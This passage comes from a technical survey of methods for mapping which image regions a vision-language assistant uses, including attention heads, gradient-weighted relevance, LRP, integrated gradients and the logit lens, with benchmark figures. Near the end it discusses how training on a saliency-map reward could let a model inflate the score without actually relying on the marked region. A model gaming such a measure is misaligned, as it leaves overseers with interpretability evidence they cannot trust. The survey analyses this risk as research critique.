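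Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *To Sink or Not to Sink* that some sinks originate in the vision encoder, which is a reason not to simply delete sinks from an attention map. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, most image tokens leave the encoder with a vector length below 60, but three to five per image exceed 100, and these receive about seven times as much attention from the decoder as the rest. Inside the decoder, they stand out in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, not in the two that mark the language model's own sinks.

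These encoder sinks do carry content. Luo and colleagues passed image tokens through the decoder in isolation and collected the words it predicted from them. Across 300 pictures of cats, the encoder's sinks yielded "cat" and related words far more often than ordinary tokens did. Within the encoder, attention also connects these sinks to wide areas of the foreground or background, while it connects an ordinary token mostly to its neighbours. Luo and colleagues then sorted 600 questions by how complex the picture was and how much of it the question concerned. The assistant did well on questions about the whole of a simple picture when given only the encoder's sinks as visual input. It did better on questions about details of complex pictures when the sinks were removed.

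Luo and colleagues suggest that earlier work may have mixed up the two kinds of sink. Going by the definitions, a test on dimensions 1415 and 2533 would miss many of the encoder's sinks, so the masking experiment by Kang and colleagues may provide little evidence about them. The redistribution may even have increased the weight on those sinks.

A bright spot on an empty patch of sky in a region map may come from a token with almost no content, or from one that stores a summary of the whole image. In the second case, deleting the spot hides information the model may have used to answer, but keeping it suggests that the model used the sky.

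### Which layers respond to the question

Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, showed that sinks also depend on depth. They gave an assistant the same photograph of a café with several prompts. In the middle layers, attention moved to the menu board for a question about the price of an espresso, moved to the clock for a question about the time, and spread out for a request for a description. In the early and final layers, attention went to nearly the same spots for every prompt.

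One study took the 5% of image tokens with the most attention in each layer and measured how much these sets overlapped between prompts for the same image. The overlap was large in layers where a single fixed pattern accounted for most of the variation in attention scores across prompts and words. The correlation between the overlap and the share of variation explained by the pattern was between 0.89 and 0.94 on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL.

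An average over all layers therefore mixes attention that responds to the question with a good deal that doesn't. A simple check is to ask an unrelated question about the same image and see which regions still get high attention. The finding also casts some doubt on the causal graphs in LVLM-Interpret, since they depend on attention in the last layer.

Song and Yoo also changed the attention directly. They marked a region of interest using CLIP or another vision model, then added 5 to the attention scores inside it and subtracted 2 from those outside. This multiplies the ratio of the attention weight on a token inside to that on a token outside by $e^7$, or about 1,100. Benchmark scores improved, but the main results use whichever single layer worked best on each benchmark, and Song and Yoo describe these results as an upper bound. Two of their three ways of marking the region don't use the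 question, so part of the gain may come from steering attention towards prominent objects in general.

### A few heads that locate objects

Even in the middle layers, most heads are poor guides to where an object is. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave assistants a picture and a description of one object in it, such as "third from right", and examined each head's attention at the last token of the description. The attention map averaged over heads and layers was sparse and noisy, but a handful of individual heads consistently located the described object.

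They found these heads, which they call localization heads, with two criteria. The first is the attention sum, the total weight that a head gives to the image:

$$S^{l,h}_{\text{img}} = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha^{l,h}_{i,j}$$

They averaged this over 1,000 examples from RefCOCO, a dataset that pairs descriptions with outlined objects, and dropped every head whose average fell below a threshold. They set the threshold at the sharpest bend in the curve of sorted averages, which is 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5 7B.

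The second criterion is spatial entropy, which is low when the attention forms one compact patch. Mark every cell of the grid whose weight is above the mean, and group marked cells that touch, diagonals included, into connected patches $C_1, \dots, C_N$. Then

$$H = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(C_n) \log P(C_n), \qquad P(C_n) = \frac{|C_n|}{\sum_m |C_m|}$$

where $|C_n|$ is the number of cells in a patch. A single patch of 30 cells has an entropy of 0, patches of 20 and 10 cells have 0.64, and three patches of 10 cells have 1.10. For each example, Kang and colleagues listed the ten remaining heads with the lowest entropy, then ranked the heads by how often they made the list. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, two heads of layer 14 came first and second.

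To locate an object in a new picture, the method smooths the maps of the top three heads, adds them together, keeps the cells above the mean and draws a box around the largest connected area. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover. The table gives the percentage correct on the validation sets of RefCOCO and two variants. GroundVLP is the best of the earlier methods that need no extra training. Shikra, Ferret and CogVLM are assistants trained to output boxes, on data that included these datasets.

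| System | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundVLP | 65.0 | 68.8 | 74.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, three heads | 86.5 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, three heads | 87.2 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Shikra 7B | 87.0 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| Shikra 13B | 87.8 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| Ferret 13B | 89.5 | 82.8 | 85.8 |
| CogVLM 17B | 92.8 | 88.7 | 89.8 |

Three heads out of more than a thousand are thus about as accurate as Shikra, but much less accurate than CogVLM. Kang and colleagues also used the boxes to prompt SAM, a separate segmentation model, and got outlines about as good as those of LISA, an assistant trained to segment. The quality of those outlines is partly due to SAM.

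For LLaVA-1.5 13B, the segmentation score rose from 71.7 with one head to 76.1 with three, then fell to 65.7 with five. Both criteria for selecting heads were necessary. The 13B model located 87.2% of the objects on RefCOCO with both, but only 23.9% with the attention sum alone and 31.3% with entropy alone. Choosing the best three heads separately for each picture gave only 67.4%, because a head can form a compact patch of attention in the wrong place by chance. The heads that regularly form compact patches are the ones that follow the text.

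Averaging attention over all heads hides the few that attend to the relevant object. If three heads each give 60% of their attention to a sofa that covers 60 tokens, each token gets 1% from each of those heads. Averaged over 1,024 heads, that adds only 0.003% per token. Luo and colleagues measured an average of about 0.15% for an ordinary token and more than 1% for a sink, so the three heads' contribution is about a fiftieth of what an ordinary token receives and far less than what a sink receives.

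### Locating an object and using it

These heads locate objects well, but the tests don't measure whether an answer depended on the place they mark. The selection criteria favor compact attention, and the grading measures overlap with an outlined object. Neither involves the model's output. The maps come from the end of the user's description, before the assistant has written anything.

The assistant's answers can fail to reflect what its attention heads locate. When Kang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 7B to write the coordinates of the described object, it was right in 2.9% of cases on RefCOCOg, while three of its heads gave the right box in 82.3%. Some of the gap may come from trouble with the format of coordinates. Still, the heads' map would usually have been a plausible but wrong explanation of the coordinates LLaVA wrote.

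Researchers debated the same issue for text models years earlier. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks with a single attention layer and found rank correlations of 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradient-based importance, depending on the task. For a negative film review, they could also move the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction, and they argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for it. The correlations were much higher, at 0.48 to 0.84, in simpler networks that don't mix words together before the attention layer, but vision-language assistants do a great deal of this mixing.

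Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights by hand for each text while keeping the rest of the network fixed, so a trained model might never produce those weights. They also showed that some of the tasks barely needed attention. On one news dataset, uniform weights scored 0.960 and learned weights 0.964, so it is unsurprising that changing the weights had little effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter were able to train whole models that predicted the same labels with different attention, but the new weights were usually less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler model. The simpler model scored 0.753 at predicting diabetes from hospital records with the original weights and 0.503 with the new ones. On another medical task, both sets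 of weights worked equally well.

The reply shows that attention weights aren't arbitrary, but not that they reveal what an output depended on. For example, in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a text model sometimes uses a word that its instruction forbids. Its average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was about the same when it failed (0.011) as when it obeyed (0.012).

The way to settle the matter for particular heads is to interfere with them. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, did this with Qwen3-VL 8B and comic strips of six panels. They asked what was happening in each panel in turn and recorded how much attention every head gave to each panel. If $A^{l,h}_{k,k}$ is the attention to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$, the gaze score is

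$$\text{GazeScore}(l,h) = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{k=1}^{6} A^{l,h}_{k,k}$$

The score identifies heads whose attention moves with the question, which can't be determined from how compact a head's attention is in a single picture. The gaze heads are the 100 highest-scoring of the model's 1,152 heads (8.7%), and the highest scores were concentrated in layers 20 to 28 of 36. While the model narrated a strip freely, these heads' attention moved from panel to panel along with the text.

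Gandikota and Bau then forced the image attention of the gaze heads onto one panel, changed nothing else, and asked the model what the main event of the strip was. Another language model judged which panel the answer described. The answer matched the chosen panel in 83.1% of 3,000 trials, compared with 16.7% by chance. Forcing randomly selected other heads instead gave a match rate of 14.6%, and forcing all heads produced gibberish. In ordinary photographs, the same intervention made the model name the object in a chosen box 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for other heads.

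Localization heads also redirected the answers in this test, but less reliably, and at ten heads each they hardly overlapped with the gaze heads. The difference between locating an object and controlling the answer is clearest in LLaVA-1.5 13B, where three heads locate 87.2% of the objects on RefCOCO, but forcing the best set of gaze heads redirected only 39.0% of the answers. Gandikota and Bau suspect this is because LLaVA's developers kept its vision encoder frozen during training. Image size may also contribute, since a strip six times as wide as it is tall, padded to fit LLaVA-1.5's square input, leaves each panel only about four patches wide.

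Redirection shows that the gaze heads can control an answer when someone overrides them, but not that an undisturbed answer depends on them. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested both in a follow-up, *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. They showed Qwen3-VL a row of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as which letter was inside the star. This time they selected heads by causal effect. They copied the query vectors of individual heads from a run with a different picture and question, and kept the heads that most strongly shifted the answer to the other panel.

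Copying the 32 heads found this way together moved the answer to the intended panel in 74.0% of cases, compared with 64.2% for the 100 heads from the earlier paper, which were chosen by where they attend. The gap was larger when the heads received the image content of the other picture (93.7% against 50.0%). The two sets share 23 heads, so where a head attends is a useful first filter, though a weaker one than the effect of changing it.

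Gandikota and colleagues then blocked their 32 heads from attending to the image at the position where the model writes the answer. The answer stayed the same in 88.2% of cases, because tokens between the word "star" and the answer had already picked up the letter from the image. When they blocked that route as well, the share of unchanged answers fell to 2.6%. An attention map from the answer position would have marked the correct panel in these cases, but it would have shown attention that the answer did not need and missed the other route.

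## Gradients and relevance propagation

An attention weight measures how much one position attends to another. The gradient of the target with respect to that weight measures whether that attention mattered for the word. Multiplying the two picks out connections that *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* calls both "used" and "useful".

### Weighting attention by its gradient

A head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is the vector the head retrieves from position $j$. If $z$ is the logit of the chosen word, the chain rule gives

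$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial z}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

The gradient is large when adding more of $v_j$ at position $i$ would raise the logit. It therefore depends on what the head retrieved, which raw attention does not, so an attention sink with a tiny value vector tends to get a tiny gradient. Multiplying the gradient by $\alpha_{ij}$ gives a rough estimate of how far the logit would fall if that weight alone dropped to zero.

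Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, turned this product into a rule that many later methods build on. For each layer, in order from first to last, compute

$$\bar{A} = \text{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A^h \odot A^h)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A} R$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. $R$ starts as the identity matrix, because before the first layer each token contains only its own information. The region map is the row of $R$ for the position that predicts the word, keeping only the image columns. Researchers call the rule T-MM, TMME or CheferCAM.

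An invented example has two image tokens, one for a sofa and one for a bare wall, and one text position that predicts "sofa". The model has two layers with one head each. The gradients not listed here are zero.

| Layer | Reading | Attention | Gradient | Product, negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wall token reads sofa token | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | text reads sofa token | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
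| 1 | text reads wall token | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | text reads sofa token | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | text reads wall token | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | text reads itself | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

With the tokens in the order sofa, wall, text, the two updates give

$$R_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.94 & 0.30 & 1.30 \end{pmatrix}$$

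In the map, the sofa scores 0.94 and the wall 0.30. The sofa's score is the sum of 0.40 and 0.30 from direct readings in the two layers, 0.12 that arrived through the wall token, and 0.12 that the text position had already read in layer 1. Averaging raw attention over the layers reverses this ranking, with 0.15 for the sofa and 0.55 for the wall.

In layer 1 of the example, reading the wall also lowered the logit, but the rule discards the −0.5 that records this. If the −0.5 stayed in the calculation, the wall's final score would be −0.35. The map therefore shows the wall as weak support for "sofa", although on balance it counted against that answer.

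Chefer and colleagues tested the rule on models that don't write answers word by word. On LXMERT, which answers questions about images, accuracy held up well even after they removed more than 80% of the image tokens, starting with the lowest-scoring ones. On DETR, an object detector, they turned the maps into object outlines and got an average precision of 13.1, compared with 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout.

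### What changes in an assistant

In a decoder, the causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones, so $R$ is triangular. As with rollout, this may favour early image tokens.

Each gradient is also computed for a single target, so making a separate map for each word of a 50-word answer takes 50 backward passes. The adaptation in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* saves time by summing a loss over selected words and making one pass, but opposite effects can then cancel before the rule drops negative values. It also rescales every row to sum to one and uses only the last few layers. As printed, its formula keeps the positive gradients of the loss, which would highlight attention that made the words less likely, so the sign is worth checking before reusing the formula.

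Depth seems to be the biggest problem. When Shen ran T-MM through all the layers of Qwen2.5-VL 32B, the rank correlation between its maps and records of where people looked was −0.153. With only the last 12 layers, it was 0.171. Shen attributes the difference to noise that builds up from the early layers. *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation* (2023) had already criticized T-MM for giving equal weight to a layer's attention and the relevance accumulated before it, which can scatter the map over disconnected patches.

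T-MM-style scores worked better for identifying which image tokens an assistant doesn't need. *Task-Related Token Compression in Multimodal Large Language Models from an Explainability Perspective* (2025) averaged such scores over the answer tokens for LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and VILA1.5, and reported that keeping only the high-scoring image tokens did not hurt performance. Those tokens were therefore sufficient, but image tokens are so redundant that other selections might have been too.

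### GLIMPSE and the weighting of layers

Shen's GLIMPSE keeps the product of attention and positive gradient but replaces the plain averages with weights. Within a layer, each head gets a weight that depends on how much it attends to the places where its gradient is positive:

$$w_h = \text{softmax}_h\!\left(\frac{1}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i,j} (g^h_{ij})^+ A^h_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (g^h_{ij})^+}\right)$$

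The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so at Shen's setting of $\lambda = 0.5$ the best head can outweigh the worst by a factor of at most $e^2$, or about 7, and usually outweighs it by much less. This may be why replacing the weights with a simple average lowered the rank correlation only from 0.250 to 0.234.

The layer weights matter far more. Layer $\ell$ gets a weight proportional to the total size of its gradients times $e^{0.2\ell}$. This exponential factor strongly favours late layers, and the last 20 of the model's roughly 64 layers account for 98% of its sum. GLIMPSE then accumulates relevance through the layers much as T-MM does, repeats this for every generated token, and adds up the token maps using the confidence and question weights described earlier.

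Shen compared the methods on questions from VQA-HAT, a dataset with human attention maps. For deletion and insertion, the log-likelihood of the answer is scaled so that the blurred picture scores 0 and the intact picture scores 1. The table gives the area under each curve for the first 30% of patches.

| Method | Rank correlation with human maps | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
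|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Rollout | −0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| T-MM, all layers | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| T-MM, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human maps | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

GLIMPSE beats every other automatic method here, but much of the gain comes from giving the early layers less weight. Without this exponential weighting, its rank correlation fell to −0.167, about as bad as plain T-MM. Shen also reports results from the settings that scored best, which probably overstates GLIMPSE's performance a little.

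The human maps in the last row predicted the model's behaviour better than any method that used its gradients, even though the people who made them knew nothing about the model. Qwen2.5-VL probably relies on much the same regions as people do for these questions, and the gradient methods recover them imperfectly. Human maps may also have an advantage because they cover whole objects, whereas scattered deletions often leave enough of an object for a model to recognise it.

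### DEX-AR and gradients within a layer

DEX-AR, by Bousselham and colleagues, computes relevance at each layer separately instead of passing it between layers. At each layer $\ell$, it applies the model's final vocabulary projection to the hidden state at the position that predicts the word, as if the model ended there, to get an intermediate logit for the word. It then takes the gradient of that logit with respect to the same layer's attention weights, keeping only the row for the predicting position.

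DEX-AR then weights each head by its largest gradient on any image token minus its largest gradient on any text token, or by zero if the difference is negative. A head with maxima of 0.5 on the image and 0.2 on the text gets a weight of 0.3, while one with 0.5 and 0.8 is filtered out. The map for a word is the weighted sum of the image gradients over all heads and layers, rescaled to between 0 and 1. DEX-AR combines the word maps using the token weights described earlier.

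Filtering by the largest gradient, rather than the average, avoids a bias towards large objects over small ones. On LLaVA, a measure of how strongly the map favours the object over the background rose from 1.64 to 3.64 with this filter, but fell to 1.09 with filtering by average gradients.

T-MM multiplies the gradient by the attention weight, but DEX-AR does not. If a head gives a patch an attention weight of 0.001 with a gradient of 5, T-MM scores the connection at 0.005, while DEX-AR scores it at 5 before weighting the head. DEX-AR's maps therefore show where more attention would have raised the word's logit, which isn't quite the same as showing what the word depended on.

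Bousselham and colleagues tested this by replacing up to 90% of the pixels with the dataset's mean colour, starting with the highest-ranked. As they replaced more pixels, they measured the ratio of the correct answer's perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the answer is under the model) to its perplexity with the intact picture. The score is the area under the curve of this ratio, and higher is better. If replacing pixels had no effect, the ratio would stay at 1 and the score would be 0.9.

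On ImageNet images with LLaVA-1.5, DEX-AR scored 2.31, raw attention 2.17 and T-MM 2.06, which correspond to average perplexities of about 2.6, 2.4 and 2.3 times the original. On VQAv2 questions, every method scored between 0.88 and 0.93, so removing even the highest-ranked pixels had almost no effect on average, and this test can't distinguish the methods. DEX-AR's lead on ImageNet was much larger with BakLLaVA, which has a different language model. DEX-AR scored 18.1 there, and the next best method scored 13.5.

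DEX-AR was also much better at locating objects. On LLaVA-1.5, its maps had a 36.3% overlap with the outlines of objects in Pascal VOC photographs, compared with 21.0% for T-MM and 19.1% for raw attention. This is nearly double the overlap of raw attention, but DEX-AR improved on raw attention's perplexity score by only 6%. DEX-AR is also quick, taking 0.71 seconds per image compared with 6.2 for T-MM, probably because it doesn't multiply large matrices through all the layers.

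### Grad-CAM inside the decoder

Grad-CAM, an older method for image classifiers, weights a network's activations by their gradients. Bousselham and colleagues adapt it to an assistant by picking a layer and scoring image token $j$ from its hidden state $h_j$:

$$s_j = \Big(\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_j} \cdot h_j\Big)^+$$

The gradients depend heavily on the layer at which they are taken. The image tokens' hidden states after the last layer can no longer affect the word, so their gradients are zero. Gradients taken just before the last layer capture only the effect these states have on the word through that layer.

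In *From Redundancy to Relevance*, Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2025) present LLaVA-CAM, which adapts Grad-CAM to follow the flow of visual information through the decoder. They found that the flow converged in particular layers, and that the layer they call the cliff differed between contexts. Using a fixed layer could therefore work for one question but miss most of the flow for another. This might explain some of LLaVA-CAM's misses in the pointing game that Chen and colleagues ran.

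### Relevance that adds up

The scores from T-MM have no natural unit. A score of 0.94 for the sofa doesn't mean that the sofa contributed 0.94 to anything. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, instead divides the logit itself among the inputs. It starts with the logit at the output and hands it back one layer at a time, so that the total stays the same:

$$\sum_i R_i^{\,l-1} = \sum_j R_j^{\,l}$$

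In a linear layer, LRP gives each input relevance in proportion to its contribution. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit, giving it a value of 2, and the unit has relevance 2, the inputs receive relevance 3 and −1. Unlike T-MM, LRP keeps evidence against the word being explained. If a model wrongly answers "yes" to "Is there a lamp?", LRP could mark a region that pushed the answer towards "no", while GLIMPSE and DEX-AR would leave that region blank.

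In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derived rules for the transformer operations that these simple rules don't fit. When a head multiplies an attention weight by a retrieved value, each factor gets half the relevance. For example, if the weight is 0.4, the value is 5 and their product has relevance 2, the weight and the value each get 1. The value's half continues to the token's content, while the weight's half passes through the softmax to the query and the key. An image token can therefore receive relevance for the attention it attracted as well as for the content the head retrieved from it.

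For the softmax, let $x_i$ be the scores that go in, $s_i$ the weights that come out, and $R_i$ the relevance of those weights. Each score receives

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Big(R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j\Big)$$

The bracket is positive when a token's share of the relevance exceeds its share of the attention. With scores of 1.4 and 0, the weights are about 0.8 and 0.2. If their relevances are 0.9 and 0.1, the first score receives 0.14 and the second nothing. The missing 0.86 goes to a hidden constant, because a softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. AttnLRP therefore conserves relevance only if the part absorbed by such constants is counted. It passes relevance through normalisation layers unchanged, because the approach used for the softmax would lose about 99% of it there.

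An earlier method, CP-LRP, stops relevance at the softmax and propagates it only through the values. AttnLRP also propagates relevance through the softmax, which is one of the main differences between the two methods, although Shen describes AttnLRP as using only the values too.

Achtibat and colleagues tested next-word prediction on Wikipedia text with LLaMA-2 7B. They removed tokens from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two resulting curves, where larger is better. AttnLRP scored 10.9, T-MM 9.8, CP-LRP 7.9, and the plain product of input and gradient 0.2. On an image classifier, AttnLRP scored 6.2 and T-MM 2.6, but most of that lead came from a variant of the linear rule that reduces noise in vision networks, rather than from the attention rules. Both LRP methods used this variant, and adding it had raised CP-LRP's score from 2.5 to 6.1.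 It is probably also worth using when carrying relevance back through an assistant's image encoder.

*Revisiting LRP* points out that LRP methods for transformers ignore the encoding of token positions, which also breaks conservation. LRP needs a rule for every operation in a network, but *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) reduces the work of adapting it to new models by following the graph that software already builds to compute gradients. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) applies AttnLRP to LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL as part of a method to reduce hallucination.

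### Integrated gradients and the baseline image

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, also gives scores that add up, but to the difference between two pictures. For a target $f$, a picture $x$ and a baseline picture $\tilde{x}$, such as a black or blurred one, pixel $i$ scores

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\tilde{x} + a(x - \tilde{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\, da, \qquad \sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$$

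In practice, one fades the baseline into the picture in steps and averages the gradient over them. This helps when the target levels off. Suppose a target is twice a pixel's brightness, up to a maximum of 1. At full brightness the gradient is zero, even though the pixel raised the target from 0 to 1. The average gradient between black and full brightness is 1, which attributes the whole increase to the pixel.

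However, the baseline can hide evidence. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero regardless of how the model used it, so the attribution map may omit a black dog. LRP needs no baseline image, although its rules also involve choices about what counts as zero.

Integrated gradients did poorly on LLaVA-1.5 in tests by Bousselham and colleagues, scoring 1.63 on ImageNet against 2.17 for raw attention. On BakLLaVA it had the second-best score, 13.5, when they removed the highest-ranked pixels first. But it also scored 12.8 when they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, a test where a good map should score low. The ranking hardly mattered, perhaps because the pixel scores are so scattered that removing pixels in either order ruins the whole image.

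### What the methods cost

T-MM and GLIMPSE need the full attention tables and their gradients. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, which has 1,024 heads, the tables for a 640-token sequence take about 0.8 GB at two bytes per number, and the gradients take the same amount. At 3,000 tokens, which a high-resolution picture can easily produce, the tables and gradients take about 18 GB each.

Fast attention kernels such as FlashAttention save this memory by computing attention in small blocks without storing the whole table. They don't return attention weights, so attribution methods that need them must use a slower implementation. DEX-AR uses only one row of the table per head, about 6 MB at 3,000 tokens.

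LRP takes about as long as an ordinary backward pass. Its memory use is manageable if only some layers' activations are stored and the rest are recomputed. According to Achtibat and colleagues, LRP with this recomputation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Methods that remove one token at a time need a forward pass for every token, but almost no extra memory.

Long answers make these problems worse for methods that treat each word separately. GLIMPSE needs 200 backward passes for a 200-token answer. Gradients in deep networks also fluctuate sharply between nearly identical inputs, and each word's map has its own noise. Averaging the maps can reduce noise that differs from word to word, but not a pattern that early layers add to every map.

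### A map as a training reward

In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) do not use gradients, so that their map is fast enough to compute throughout training. The map sums each image token's direct contributions to the word's logit. For each head and layer, they take the vector that the predicting position retrieves from the token, multiply it by the attention weight, and project it onto the word's entry in the vocabulary. They drop negative totals, as T-MM does. An ordinary run of the model already computes nearly everything the map needs.

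They compared it with other methods on captions that Qwen2.5-VL 3B wrote for 1,000 COCO photographs. The scores are on a scale like Shen's, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Deletion, first 5% | Deletion, first 30% | Insertion, first 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 86.2 | 78.3 | 28.0 |
| Raw attention | 84.4 | 73.5 | 16.0 |
| Rollout | 84.8 | 58.5 | 38.4 |
| Token activation map | 83.9 | 73.3 | 45.2 |
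| AttnLRP | 76.4 | 52.9 | 45.7 |
| Saliency-R1's map | 71.0 | 50.3 | 45.2 |

The low-compute map does best on deletion and about equals AttnLRP on insertion. On a second dataset, OpenPSG, AttnLRP led on insertion at 30%, by 39.7 to 35.9. The comparison doesn't include T-MM, and rollout does much better here than in Shen's test.

Counting only direct contributions works well for these captions but could fail for answers to questions, because it misses information that reaches the answer through intermediate tokens. Gandikota and colleagues found this indirect route in Qwen3-VL.

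Gong and colleagues then used the map to train Qwen2.5-VL to reason in writing before it answers. They used 8,080 questions, each with a human-drawn box around the relevant part of the picture. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was the sum of scores for a correct answer, the right format, and the share of the map that fell inside the box. For this training, they computed the map by tracing visual information through the written reasoning to the answer.

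Accuracy improved on most benchmarks. The full procedure, which began with ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples, raised the 7B model's score on ChartQA from 84.0 to 88.2 and on POPE, a test of object hallucination, from 86.7 to 88.1, but lowered its score on MMBench from 82.8 to 81.8. The map reward accounts for only part of the gain. Adding it to the same training raised the average over nine benchmarks by 1.5%. Training on the map reward alone gave an average only 0.6% lower than using all three parts, so rewarding attention to the right place seems to help the model answer.

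The share of the map inside the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1%, but it reached 25.3% without the map reward. Gong and colleagues present the increase as better interpretability and treat agreement with the boxes as a sign of faithful reasoning. That confuses plausibility with faithfulness, because the reward penalises a map for marking background even when the model used it.

Training of this kind can also make the map a less reliable measure of what the model uses. The reward counts only positive, direct contributions along one route, so a model could increase it by relying on the boxed region or by using the background in ways the map doesn't register, such as through the question tokens. The risk is smaller than if the training sent gradients through the map, since the reward only chooses among responses the model already writes. But Gong and colleagues appear to have measured the improvement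 with the same kind of map they rewarded. Checking the trained model with AttnLRP, or removing the boxed regions and seeing whether its answers change, would give much better evidence that it relies on them.

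## Reading image tokens through the vocabulary

Another way to map a word to image regions is to compare the image tokens' hidden states directly with the word's entry in the vocabulary. This method doesn't use attention or gradients, so it needs only one ordinary run of the model and works with fast attention kernels.

### The logit lens

The decoder scores words by multiplying its final hidden state by an output matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. The logit lens applies this matrix to other hidden states. For image token $i$ after layer $l$, the score of word $w$ is

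$$a_i^l(w) = u_w \cdot h_i^l$$

where $u_w$ is the word's row. Listing the highest-scoring words for one token gives a label for its patch. Arranging one word's scores over all the image tokens gives a region map for that word. Some researchers apply a softmax first, as in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), so that the words compete within each patch.

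This map is specific to a word, unlike raw attention. But it doesn't depend on the question, just as the image tokens' hidden states don't. The map for "sofa" is the same whether the user asks about the dog or the wall, and it exists even if the assistant never writes "sofa".

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured how often the labels make sense. They showed GPT-5 a marked patch with its five top words and asked whether any of them fitted the picture. Averaged over 15 models and all layers, the logit lens gave a fitting word for 24% of image tokens. It did much better in late layers, reaching 60–80% in models built on the language model OLMo. Their method, which compares each image token with stored hidden states of words from about three million captions, gave a fitting word for 68%. A poor logit-lens label therefore doesn't mean that the token lacks the content.

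One problem is that the output matrix is meant to predict the next word, not to describe the current input. Krojer and colleagues found that the logit lens gave "potato" for a patch showing the word "couch" in an image of printed text. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that late-layer image tokens often decode to commas, articles and prepositions, which may be why words like "a" and "in" get bright maps.

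### The link to class activation mapping

Class activation mapping, or CAM, was designed for image classifiers that average their final feature vectors $f_i$ over $N$ positions and multiply the average by a class vector $u_c$. The class score is then

$$z_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_c \cdot f_i$$

so position $i$ contributes $u_c \cdot f_i / N$, and CAM plots these contributions. Grad-CAM weights the features by the gradient of the class score, which here is proportional to $u_c$, so it gives the same map.

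In an assistant, the logit of a word $w$ is $u_w \cdot h_t$, where $u_w$ is the word's row of the output matrix and $h_t$ is the final hidden state at the predicting position. The gradient of this logit with respect to $h_t$ is $u_w$, so the supplement to *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* argues that the Grad-CAM weights are $u_w$ too. Applying them to the final hidden state $h_i$ of each image token gives $u_w \cdot h_i$, which is the logit lens at the last layer.

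The formula is the same, but the map now shows how closely each image token's final state resembles the word's vector, instead of contributions to the word's logit. A classifier's score is the sum of its CAM values, but the final states of the image tokens have no effect on that logit. The argument works only by applying the gradient from the predicting position to the image tokens.

### Token activation maps

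TAM, the method in the same paper, first sets the negative values in these last-layer maps to zero. The next step is meant to remove whatever a word's map shares with the maps of earlier words.

For target word $i$, TAM first estimates the shared part as a weighted average of the raw maps $A_k$ of the earlier words, including those in the prompt:

$$E_i = \frac{\sum_{k<i} r_{ik} A_k}{\sum_{k<i} r_{ik}}$$

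The weight $r_{ik}$ is the target word's logit-lens score at the earlier word's position, or zero if the score is negative or the two words are identical. TAM then chooses the scale $s$ that makes $sE_i$ as close as possible to $A_i$ in squared error, and subtracts:

$$s = \frac{A_i \cdot E_i}{E_i \cdot E_i}, \qquad R_i = A_i - sE_i$$

This example of the subtraction uses invented scores for the photograph of the dog. To keep the example short, only "dog" and "sofa" count as earlier words, and for "lamp", "sofa" has three times the weight of "dog".

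| Map | Dog | Sofa | Side table | Wall |
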